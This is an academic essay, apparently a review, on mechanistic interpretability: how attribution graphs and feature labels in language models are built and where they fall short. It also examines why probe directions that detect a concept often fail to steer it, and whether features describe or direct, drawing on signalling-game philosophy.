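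### The choice of receiver

In Lewis's game, the receiver chooses the act, so it is clear where to look for a signal's effect. A network has many receivers, and researchers have to choose one. Features that track the rhyme activate the "rabbit" feature, which then feeds into features that prepare a comparison. The "rabbit" feature promotes "rabbit" at the end of the line and "like" after "was", so a description of what it promotes depends on which position researchers examine.

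Ameisen and colleagues find that features are easiest to label near the network's input and output, which is consistent with Arad and colleagues' scores. The features in between are more abstract, and researchers may need to look at their connections to other features to label them.

One such feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It activates later features for sums ending in 5. When the researchers looked only at example texts, they mistook features of this kind, which respond to the numbers being added, for ones that represent the sum, because a number ending in 5 usually came next.

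The same feature is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year 1995. Given the journal's founding year, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, so the model is in effect doing the same sum. Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but an indirect effect strong enough to change it. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

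A feature can also promote an output that is wrong as an answer but useful to later layers. When the model completes the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly writes 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote "9" by default, but they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication when other features indicate another step. A label based only on direct outputs might be "9", which would be wrong as the final answer.

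It makes sense to describe such features by the later features they promote. One can do this from the weights alone by multiplying a feature's decoder directions by the encoder directions of later features, but many of the largest products are between features that never fire together, so those connections have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got more sensible results by weighting the connections by how often and how strongly the features fire together. This requires running a corpus through the model, which removes one of the main attractions of output-centric labels. The weighting also tends to miss suppression, because a feature that always suppresses another never fires at the same time as it.

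### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas and rabbit examples come from that quarter. Even there, they think they have found only a small part of what the model does. If a graph contains no sign of planning or some other mechanism, that is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

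Many of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that fires on the text after option B, but it doesn't show why the model attends to that option rather than the others, which is the interesting part of the computation. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring features, now offers graphs that include attention, so this gap may be closing.

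Other failures come from the features themselves. When someone disguised a request for malicious code with odd capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also include only active features by default, so they can miss an important step in which one feature stops another from firing, as when recognising a famous name suppresses the features for "can't answer".

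The interventions are also often far outside the normal range. For example, the rabbit experiments used multipliers of −10 and −15. Ameisen and colleagues think they need such large values because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. This is plausible, but strong steering still calls for the usual caution.

Labels like "say Austin" also suggest that a single feature promotes each word, which may not be true of the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but each feature was active in only some. This is why the researchers group features by hand.

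Graphs of single prompts can also miss a more general method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may give the right answer on each prompt while breaking up a structure that the model uses for all of them.

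Some of these problems might disappear if researchers traced the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons can be as sparse as SAE features, and they trace circuits through neurons without a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on measures that included interpretability. Tracing neurons would avoid the risk of describing a replacement that works differently from the model, but researchers would still have to label units that often respond to several unrelated things.

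## Why the direction that detects a concept may fail to control it

Most of the experiments so far began with a feature and tried to find out what it means or does. Researchers also begin with a concept, such as truthfulness, collect texts with and without it, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. They often then steer along the probe's direction, assuming that it will also control the concept. This assumption can fail even when the network represents the concept in a very simple way.

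### The best detector corrects for noise

Suppose someone wants to detect positive restaurant reviews from two numbers in a network's activations, h₁ and h₂. h₁ tends to be higher for positive reviews, but also for long ones, while h₂ depends only on length. A good detector subtracts some of h₂ from h₁ to correct for length. Pushing the activations along the detector's direction would therefore lower h₂ as well as raise h₁. But making a review shorter doesn't make it more positive, so this direction is a poor one to push along.

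More exactly, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without the concept. Their difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, is the *mean difference*. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each group, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same Σ, the best linear detector is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Say that h₁ is higher by 1 on average in positive reviews and h₂ is the same in both groups, so Δμ = (1, 0). Say also that both numbers have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.8. Then

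w = (1/0.36) (1, −0.8)

which points about 39° away from Δμ.

A common measure of a detector is its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With h₁ alone, the group averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the AUC is Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the score h₁ − 0.8h₂, the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. Including h₂ therefore raises the AUC to about 0.88, even though the concept doesn't change h₂.

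A step of length 1 along this detector adds (0.78, −0.62) to the activations. It lowers h₂ and raises h₁ by 0.78, whereas the same step along Δμ would raise h₁ by 1. Later layers would then receive activations typical of a shorter, more positive review. In this example, the angle between the detector and Δμ can't exceed 45° however strong the correlation is, but real activations have thousands of coordinates and the angle can be much larger.

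The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers train linear models to read mental states from recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that such a model may give weight to a source with no relevant signal because this helps cancel noise from elsewhere. The standard remedy comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. It turns the *detector direction* w into a *pattern direction*

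a = Σ_h w

where Σ_h is the covariance of the activations from both groups together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the detector's score. In the review example, h₂ has no covariance with the score, so a points along Δμ, and the same holds for the best linear detector in general. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon needs to know where a function originates, which isn't the same as knowing which measurements predict it best.

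Unlike an SAE feature, a probe has only one vector, so anyone who steers with that vector uses a detector direction as if it were a pattern direction.

The pattern direction may also fail to steer the model. If the positive reviews in the sample are also longer, Δμ will partly reflect length. Δμ also only measures how activations differ between the two groups, and later layers may not use that difference.

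### Between the detector and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used a series of directions that runs from the detector to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ means less correction for correlated noise. In the review example, the direction is 39° from Δμ when λ is 0, 22° when λ is 1 and 4° when λ is 10. Sadeghi and Becker give λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate, and τ is 1 in the example.

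They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They steered the models along each direction just strongly enough to change their predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount, measured by KL divergence.

In the layer studied most closely, detection worked best near λ = τ, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

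They then repeated the comparison at ten depths for each model and concept. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detecting directions did, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no steering effect.

How much worse the detector steers depends partly on the texts. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompts had an extra instruction. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a second version with matching texts. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect:

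| Concept | Model | Different texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

For sentiment, the detector looked like a decent steering direction only before the texts were matched. The 130% for Gemma arose because removing the instruction cut the mean difference's own effect by about two thirds, which lowered the baseline the detector was compared against. Even in that case, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

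For sentiment, directions partway along the series steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference in the main experiment, but with matching texts this advantage remained only in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker also checked whether simple geometry could account for the results. If the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, the relative effect of a direction should be

(strength allowed for w_λ / strength allowed for Δμ) × cos(w_λ, Δμ)

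At the detector end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, or an angle of roughly 63° to 76°. The limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, too little to make up for the angle. Over the whole series, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. Two smooth curves that rise together will usually have a high correlation, so the actual values are a better test. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the formula predicted 38%, 33% and 33% for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while the measured values were 21%, 25% and 64%. Geometry seems to explain most of the gap in Llama and Qwen, but another factor is involved in Gemma.

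All of these effects are shifts in log-probabilities, and a shift may be too small to change the model's answer.

### A perfect detector of invented places

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.000). Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

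They compared two detection directions with a direction for refusing to answer. The first detection direction was the mean difference between activations for invented and real things. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, so the two were almost at right angles, and steering along it made the model refuse less often. Because this direction was a mean difference, noise in a trained probe can't explain why it failed to increase refusals.

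The second detection direction came from output tokens. It was the average unembedding vector of cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately" and "There", minus the average for more confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction was the average for words like "cannot" and "No" minus the average for words like "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, the figure the paper emphasises most.

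The token-based direction separates questions about invented things from questions about real ones, but calling it a detector is a little misleading because it is constructed to promote cautious openings. It also steers fairly well. In a test on 20 questions about invented things, the model refused 12 (60%) without steering and 17 (85%) with this direction added. Adding the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it produced 16 refusals, which is practically the same as 17 in a test this small. On the larger set, the token-based direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

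Galeone and colleagues also rotated the token-based direction by 15° towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones, while the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But the comparison is with no steering, so it doesn't show that the rotation caused the improvement.

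The cosine of 0.12 may mostly reflect the choice of words. "I" is on the promoted list for both directions and "The" is on the subtracted list for both, while "It" is on opposite sides. The detection direction uses five words on each side and the refusal direction uses four. If all the word vectors had the same length and were otherwise unrelated, these overlaps alone would give

cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

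This is only a rough check, because real word vectors are related to each other. But it would help explain why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and why it barely changed after instruction tuning. Galeone and colleagues take this stability as evidence that pretraining fixes the geometry.

The researchers do reject the idea that a direction's cosine with a detector can predict whether the direction will steer. Their comparison case is Gemma's habit of putting code fences, the marks that set off a block of code, around any data it writes in the JSON format. Adding the unembedding vector for an opening brace minus the one for a fence removed the fences every time. The same direction also detected whether fences were coming. But a detector built from activations was nearly at right angles to this direction, so a direction can control a behavior very well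 despite having a low cosine with a detector for it.

There is also no single detection direction to compare with the steering direction. The two detectors of invented things both had AUCs of about 1, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarly low cosine between detection and refusal, at 0.20, and it refused all the questions about invented things without any steering. The two cases in Gemma did differ in how well the steering direction worked as a detector, with an AUC of about 1 for formatting and about 0.7 for refusal. Measuring this requires running the model.

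A low cosine between these directions shouldn't be very surprising, because a model could recognise perfectly that a country is invented without having any tendency to decline to answer.

### Which features carry a probe's effect

Even when a probe's direction does affect behaviour, the features most similar to it may not be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. The model replied "True" or "False" to each statement under instructions to answer deceptively, and the probe still separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

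The researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used |w · d_i|, which measures how closely each feature's decoder direction d_i matches the probe's direction w. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

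They then removed equal numbers of features from different groups and counted how often the model's answer changed. These are averages over five runs with 16 features each:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best match with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
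| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that best matched the probe affected the probe's score more than the features on both lists did, but affected the answer about half as much. The gap in their effect on answers was smaller on held-out statements, where removing 28 features that were on both lists changed 12.2% of answers and removing 28 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%. Removing random features changed 1.0%, so the probe-only features did affect answers.

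The top row of the table is the more surprising. The match |w · d_i| doesn't include how strongly a feature fires. A feature with a match of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with a match of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a selection method that accounted for strength, the 16 features it selected changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1%.

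The paper's title therefore suggests a more pessimistic conclusion than the results support. The probe found a direction that mattered, and the features that contributed most to the probe's score mattered too. Only the shortcut of finding those features from the weights alone failed.

Removing features didn't make the model honest, though. In one test of the features on both lists, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

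### Two null results

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the effect of a concept on a decision. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold, than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of prompts in which a gain or loss was either open or settled, and used the mean difference in layer 18 across 756 pairs as a direction. On other pairs, which asked the model to choose a bet or an investment, this direction ranked the two prompts correctly 81% of the time.

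Steering along this direction changed wagers very little. Wagers could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and the average rose by only 7 to 15 francs at every positive strength. Steering in the opposite direction also raised the average, by 12 francs. The median change was always zero.

Walsh and Barkett argue that the pushes weren't simply too weak, because a push in the opposite direction should then have reversed the shift. But if the small shifts were noise, weak pushes wouldn't have reversed them either. A better argument from their data is that the strongest push was 150, while the settled and open versions of the betting prompts differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If these numbers are in the same units, that push was large enough to move a typical open case as far along the direction as a settled one.

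The researchers also asked the model directly whether each gain or loss was open or settled. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. This test had problems, including repeated instructions in some prompts. Still, if steering barely changed the answer to a direct question, its failure to change a bet is weak evidence about how the model decides on bets. The researchers also steered only the last token at one layer, while the model may take the information from earlier tokens.

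*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked detection and control during training in six sizes of Pythia, a model family with public snapshots from different stages. After only 1,000 steps, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every size. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. In four of the other five, it pushed the answer the wrong way. About two of the 48 would cross the significance threshold by chance, so these exceptions may not mean much.

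Xun interprets this as a delay, in which networks represent a variable long before it has any control over their output. The early snapshots fit this well. In the largest model, the output scores at first contained almost no information about the right answer (AUC 0.52), although the probe could already detect it. By the end of training, the AUC had risen to 0.91, so the model was using the information somehow, but the probe's direction still didn't steer its output.

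For the late snapshots, it seems more likely that the probe found the wrong direction to push along. Xun never tried pushing along the mean difference, so the experiment can't rule this out. The experiment also had limited power in the two largest models, where the noise was greater than the largest effect found in any model.

### What makes a push effective

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push into parts that researchers can measure separately. Let v be the push and J the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the logits. Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then approximately

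σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations σ and the correlation run over the vocabulary and weight each token by its current probability.

*Capacity*, σ(Jv), measures how much the push changes the logits of likely tokens relative to each other. *Responsiveness*, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens before the push, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. *Alignment*, the correlation, shows whether the push favours the concept's tokens or others.

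Suppose a push raises the logits of the concept's tokens by 0.1 and leaves all others unchanged. The formula gives a gain of 0.1 × P(1 − P). If P is 10%, the probability rises by about 0.9 percentage points, but if P is 0.1%, it rises by only about 0.01. The same change in the logits can therefore look like good control in one context and no control in another.

Shafran and Geva measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four models. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could even suppress the concept. The best direction for a concept also varied a lot between contexts, with cosines between these directions mostly below 0.2, so a direction that works on average may still be wrong for a particular sentence.

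Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space, equivalent to about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes. This is another example of how detectors can put weight on coordinates that barely affect later layers.

The researchers then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. These "causal probes" steered better than ordinary ones by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So in these models, much of the gap came from how researchers had trained the probes. But the causal probes often did no better than the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute.

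### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

The detector geometry in the review example is one explanation for a gap between detection and control. It fits the results of Sadeghi and Becker and of Shafran and Geva well, because steering improved when they changed the direction but kept the concept. It can't explain Walsh and Barkett's result, because they had already used a mean difference.

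Another possibility is that the network never uses the information for that behaviour. Failed steering is weak evidence for this. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe recognised such errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from these failures, and none improved its answers. The same setup did steer refusals, so the code wasn't at fault.

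When Liu erased the concept from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference, so the model was evidently using something along the concept's direction. But it may not have been using information about this kind of failure, because the direction overlapped heavily with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers.

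The information may also have an effect that other influences outweigh. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on a set of factual questions. They divided the wrong answers into uncertain ones, which the model rarely repeated when asked again, and confident ones, which it nearly always repeated. At the same strength, steering turned 18% to 44% more of the uncertain answers into "I don't know", but only 2% to 5% more of the confident ones. The direction therefore had an effect, but it seldom changed answers that the model gave consistently.

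Galeone and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the invented places. Gemma tends strongly to copy the name from the question, and after a question about Norlandia its most likely next token is "Nor". They report that the part of the activation unrelated to detection, which they attribute mainly to copying, is about 12 times as large as the detection signal. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a space with 2,304 dimensions the rest of the activation would typically be about 48 times as large as the part along a random direction. By that comparison, the detection signal is unusually strong. Another test provides better evidence: removing the signal from the last layer left the predicted token almost unchanged.

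Finally, the intervention may be badly chosen, for example by steering at the wrong token. Steering "rabbit" towards "green" in Claude's poems worked only at the newline, so a researcher who tried only the last word would have found no effect. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and estimated the effect of pushing towards "green" at each token. The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the end of the text, where most people would probably steer.

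The most useful experiment for separating these explanations is to swap activations between two prompts that differ only in the concept, much as Huang and colleagues did with years in GPT-2 XL. With Walsh and Barkett's question, one prompt could describe an open loss and the other the same loss after it was settled, and the researcher would measure the logits for the possible wagers. Starting with the prompts themselves and then narrowing the swap gives a different result for each explanation:

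| What the researcher changes | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | The logits for the wagers stay the same | The model doesn't use the information for this decision |
| The whole activation at one layer and token | Changing the words had an effect, but this swap doesn't | The intervention is in the wrong place |
| Only the part along the detector, then only the part along the mean difference | The mean difference has a much larger effect | Detector geometry |
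| Any of the above | The logits move as expected, but the chosen wager stays the same | Other influences outweigh the effect |

A swap also removes the need to choose a strength, because the new values come from a real text. In a version used for formatting, Galeone and colleagues copied activations in layers 20 to 25 from a run without code fences into a run with them, and the fences disappeared in all ten trials.

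Prompts about a real and an invented country differ in much more than whether the country exists, so swapping the whole activation would carry over the name too. The network may also keep the same information at several tokens, so a swap at one of them might do nothing even though the model uses the information. The researcher would then have to swap activations at several tokens at once. If swapping the whole activation has an effect but swapping either single direction doesn't, the concept probably doesn't correspond to one direction in that layer, and a better probe of the same kind won't help.

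## Whether disagreement shows that a feature describes or directs

A feature that fires on business competition and promotes words about war could be a report, an order or both, like the alarm call about a hawk, so the difference between its labels doesn't by itself show which it is. The deliberation criterion suggests using the labels to check whether the feature specifies a state or an act. The signal should specify the act if the sender has already worked out what to do, but only the state if the receiver still has to work that out.

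### Two measurements of one signal

Kevin Zollman's requirement, that an indicative carry perfect information about the state but not the act and an imperative the reverse, translates into two measurements. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a state S is its *entropy*, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which is 2 bits for four equally likely states. For a signal F and an act A, let

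state information = H(S) − H(S | F)

act information = H(A) − H(A | F set by the researcher)

One finds the state information by observing which signals occur in which states. Finding the act information requires setting the signal to each of its values equally often, whatever the state, and seeing what the receiver does. Observation isn't enough here, because a signal and an act may occur together only because they share a cause.

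Suppose an animal's food is equally likely to be to the north, east, south or west, and the animal is equally likely to be facing any of these directions. It can go straight, turn right, turn around or turn left. The state is the compass direction of the food, and the act is the turn.

| Signal | Who combines the food's direction with the animal's heading | State information | Act information | Reading |
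|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is to the east" | The receiver | 2 bits | 0 bits | Descriptive |
| "Turn right" | The sender | 0 bits | 2 bits | Directive |
| Either one, if the animal always faces north | Nobody needs to | 2 bits | 2 bits | Both |

In the top row, the signal identifies where the food is, but every turn is equally likely because the heading is random. In the second row, the signal fixes the turn but leaves all four compass directions equally likely. It is sent when the food is to the east and the animal faces north, and also when the food is to the south and the animal faces east. If the animal always faces north, food to the east always requires a right turn, and the signal is like the hen's call.

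The signal in the top row affects the turn even though its act information is 0. Once the heading is known, the signal fixes the turn completely, so its act information given the heading is 2 bits. A signal that the receiver ignored would also score 2 and 0, but its act information would stay at 0 for every heading. A researcher therefore has to measure act information again in known contexts to distinguish a description that the system uses from information that it doesn't.

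Averages over contexts can mislead in other ways. In Chen's own game, each message has two parts. The first reports a fact, and the second marks whether that fact is enough to choose between two acts or the receiver must also check something the sender can't see. When the fact is enough, the first part carries 1 bit about the act. Otherwise it carries none. Averaged over both cases, it goes with the same act three quarters of the time, which gives 1 − H(¼), or about 0.19 bits. Someone who saw only this average would take the first part for a description with a slight influence on behaviour, although it decides the act in half of all cases.

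The result also depends on which states are chosen. "Turn right" carries no information about the food's compass direction, but it carries 2 bits about whether the food is to the animal's right, left, front or back. If those are the states, the signal carries 2 bits about the state and 2 about the act. Any order carries perfect information about whether the circumstances call for it, so a signal is clearly directive only when those circumstances have little else in common. Pain may be such a signal, since a sprained ankle, a hot pan and a tired muscle share little except that they all call for protecting a part of the body. *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* applies Lewis's games to signals inside a single organism and reaches the conclusion in its title, where "predominantly" is apt because the distinction comes in degrees.

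All this is an argument about what would count as describing or directing, not an established measure for features. Applying it would require a list of the states and acts that matter to a language model, and the results would depend on that list. The two numbers also have different maximums, so one would have to compare each with its own. A feature that is either on or off and fires on 1% of tokens can carry at most 0.08 bits about the text, whereas a researcher who switches it on half the time could find up to 1 bit of act information.

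### Clear and unclear labels

The two labels can roughly substitute for these measurements. If a short label accurately identifies when a feature fires, the feature probably carries a lot of information about some simple condition. If a short label accurately identifies what the feature promotes across many prompts, setting the feature probably largely determines some simple response.

| Input label | Output label | Most natural reading |
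|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | A rule that links a condition to a response, so both |
| Clear | Unclear | Descriptive |
| Unclear | Clear | Directive |
| Unclear | Unclear | The labels don't help |

In the top row, it doesn't matter whether the labels agree. The feature that fires on "Election" and promotes "year" links one thing to another, as the hen's call does. An intention to go to the shop describes and directs the same thing. The call and the intention are both pushmi-pullyu representations in Millikan's sense. The pairs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues called similar could therefore have the same kind of content as those they called complementary, although only the complementary pairs look like disagreements.

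A case where one label is clear and the other is unclear is more informative. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* gives examples of both patterns among primates. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for a snake, they stand on two legs and look around, and what they do next depends on what they see, so the call has a clear cause but leaves the response open. In the Taï forest, a chimpanzee called Brutus sometimes drummed twice on the same tree, and the group then rested for about an hour. The response to the drumming is clear, but a description of the state Brutus was reporting would be rather complicated. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that is more like the drumming, because it promotes words about reputation but has no simple description of what activates it.

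The best-known comparison of labels gives little evidence of how common features with only one clear label are. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read only pairs in which both labels had passed their tests, which would have removed most of these features.

An unclear label can also come from a poor explainer, an unsuitable corpus or a projection that doesn't work well in early layers. It can even come from a signal that works perfectly. Chen's game has 24 solutions of the relevant kind in which the players always choose the right act, but in 16 of them the main part of the message stands for one thing with one marker and for the opposite with the other. In the remaining 8, the main part corresponds to a single fact, but simulated learners that reached one of the 24 solutions ended up with one of these only about a third of the time. In the other 16, the main part alone carries 0 bits about the fact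 but about 0.19 bits about the act, so it would look faintly directive, even though it can only be interpreted together with the marker. Features in a network may well combine in the same way.

### "Primary" as a piece of information

The "primary" feature fits the descriptive pattern because it has a clear trigger and almost no measured effect on the output. Arad and colleagues rightly count its repeated "school" as a failure to steer, but the repetition is also quite good evidence of how the rest of the network uses the feature, because the later layers seem to have responded correctly to false information about the previous word.

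On the descriptive reading, the feature's content is roughly "this word is 'primary'", and later layers use it to predict the next word. They should then promote "election" in a text about American politics and "care" in one about medicine. If the feature promoted "school" in all these texts, it would be closer to a fixed rule for what to write after "primary". Amplifying the feature moderately in texts on different subjects would distinguish the two readings. If the feature is descriptive, its effect should be easy to predict within each subject but hard to summarise across them.

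A feature for "enter" gives a similar result. With it turned up, the model wrote "She saw a into a room, the room into the hall", although nobody in the sentence had entered anything. Like the "contact" feature, it counts as an output feature only because its projected tokens include the word it leads to, but the later layers seem to treat it as information about a word that isn't there. Arad and colleagues suggest that such hybrids may be less suitable for steering despite their high output scores. One would expect this if amplifying them gives the model false information about the text it has just read instead of changing what it writes about.

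### Is it only a matter of depth?

A sceptic could object that a feature's layer explains the whole pattern. Early features are close to the input text and have many layers after them, so they would have clear triggers and diffuse effects even if all features were of the same kind. Late features would show the reverse. Arad and colleagues found broadly this trend when they scored features layer by layer.

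One can reply that depth is part of what makes a signal descriptive or directive. The deliberation criterion depends on how much processing has happened and how much remains, and both change from layer to layer. Similarly, the eye's distance from the muscles is no objection to calling its signals descriptive.

That reply defends the distinction but makes the labels look redundant, because if they only track depth, the layer number would be enough. The labels are useful only if features at the same depth differ, and there is some evidence that they do. When Arad and colleagues looked only at the later layers (16 to 25 in the smaller Gemma model and 24 to 41 in the larger one), steering produced about 0.8 of a feature's projected tokens per continuation. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised this to more than 1. These ranges still cover 10 and 18 layers, so depth could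 explain part of the rise. A comparison within single layers would be more convincing.

### A forecast or an instruction

Turning up the late "hair" feature makes the model write about hair, so the feature seems a good candidate for an instruction. But its content could be either the instruction "write 'hair'" or the description "the next word is 'hair'". These are very hard to separate in a network that predicts the next word, because both imply that the feature should raise the probability of "hair".

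The way training works favours the forecast, at least at first. During pretraining, the model reads text that other people wrote. At each token, training pushes the logit of every word w in proportion to

1[w is the next word in the text] − p(w)

where the first term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and p(w) is the model's probability for the word. Nothing the model predicts can change the text. If training keeps a feature that promotes "hair", the reason is that "hair" tended to come next where the feature fired, and not that the feature made anyone write it.

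Once the model generates text, it chooses words from its own predictions and adds them to what it has written. The same feature now helps bring about the word it forecast. Developers may then train the model on its own text using rewards. In the simplest version of this, the push on each logit is proportional to

R × (1[w is the word the model wrote] − p(w))

where R is the reward, which may be negative. The formula is almost the same, but the standard of correctness has changed. "Hair" is now the right word if writing it led to a high reward, whether or not anyone else would have written it. A feature that survives this kind of training does so partly because of what it causes, and that is a much better basis for calling it an instruction.

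The ambiguity is therefore real in a model that has only been pretrained, and further training may resolve it for some features. But a feature could keep both labels, firing on the same texts and promoting the same words as before, while its content changed from a forecast to an instruction. Comparing the labels would not reveal this change, so we would need to know something about how the model was trained.

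### One signal, several receivers

The answer also depends on which receiver is meant. Zollman's own game, as Chen describes it, has one sender and two receivers who must do different things. Suppose Ann and Ben are guarding a house. In one state, Ann should go to the front door and Ben to the back, and in the other they should swap. The sender can give both the same call, which identifies the state, and let each work out where to go, or give each a separate call that means "front" or "back".

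Zollman counts the shared calls as indicative and the separate calls as imperative. The shared calls identify the state but, averaged over Ann and Ben, carry no information about the act. For Ann alone, however, each shared call always leads to the same act, so it carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about what she does. The same is true for Ben, so a shared call both describes and directs for each of them, although it only describes for the pair.

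A feature in a network has far more than two receivers. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides a network at the activation under study into an upstream system, which produces the activation, and a downstream system, which includes everything that happens afterwards. Treating the whole downstream system as the receiver gives one answer per feature, but it averages over uses that may be quite different.

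Whether a feature describes or directs may depend on what receives it, so it seems better to specify the receiver. A doctor's note can inform the patient and instruct the pharmacist, and neither has to be its real function. Similarly, a feature could describe something to one group of later features and direct another. An output-centric label would then be incomplete unless it indicated which later features' responses it summarises.

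### Triggers

A feature may also completely determine an action without directing it. A heartbeat reliably moves blood around the body, so by the measurements above it would count as a perfect instruction to the blood. But saying that the heart commands the blood to carry oxygen adds nothing to saying that it pumps. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such states *triggers* and argues that they have no directive content.

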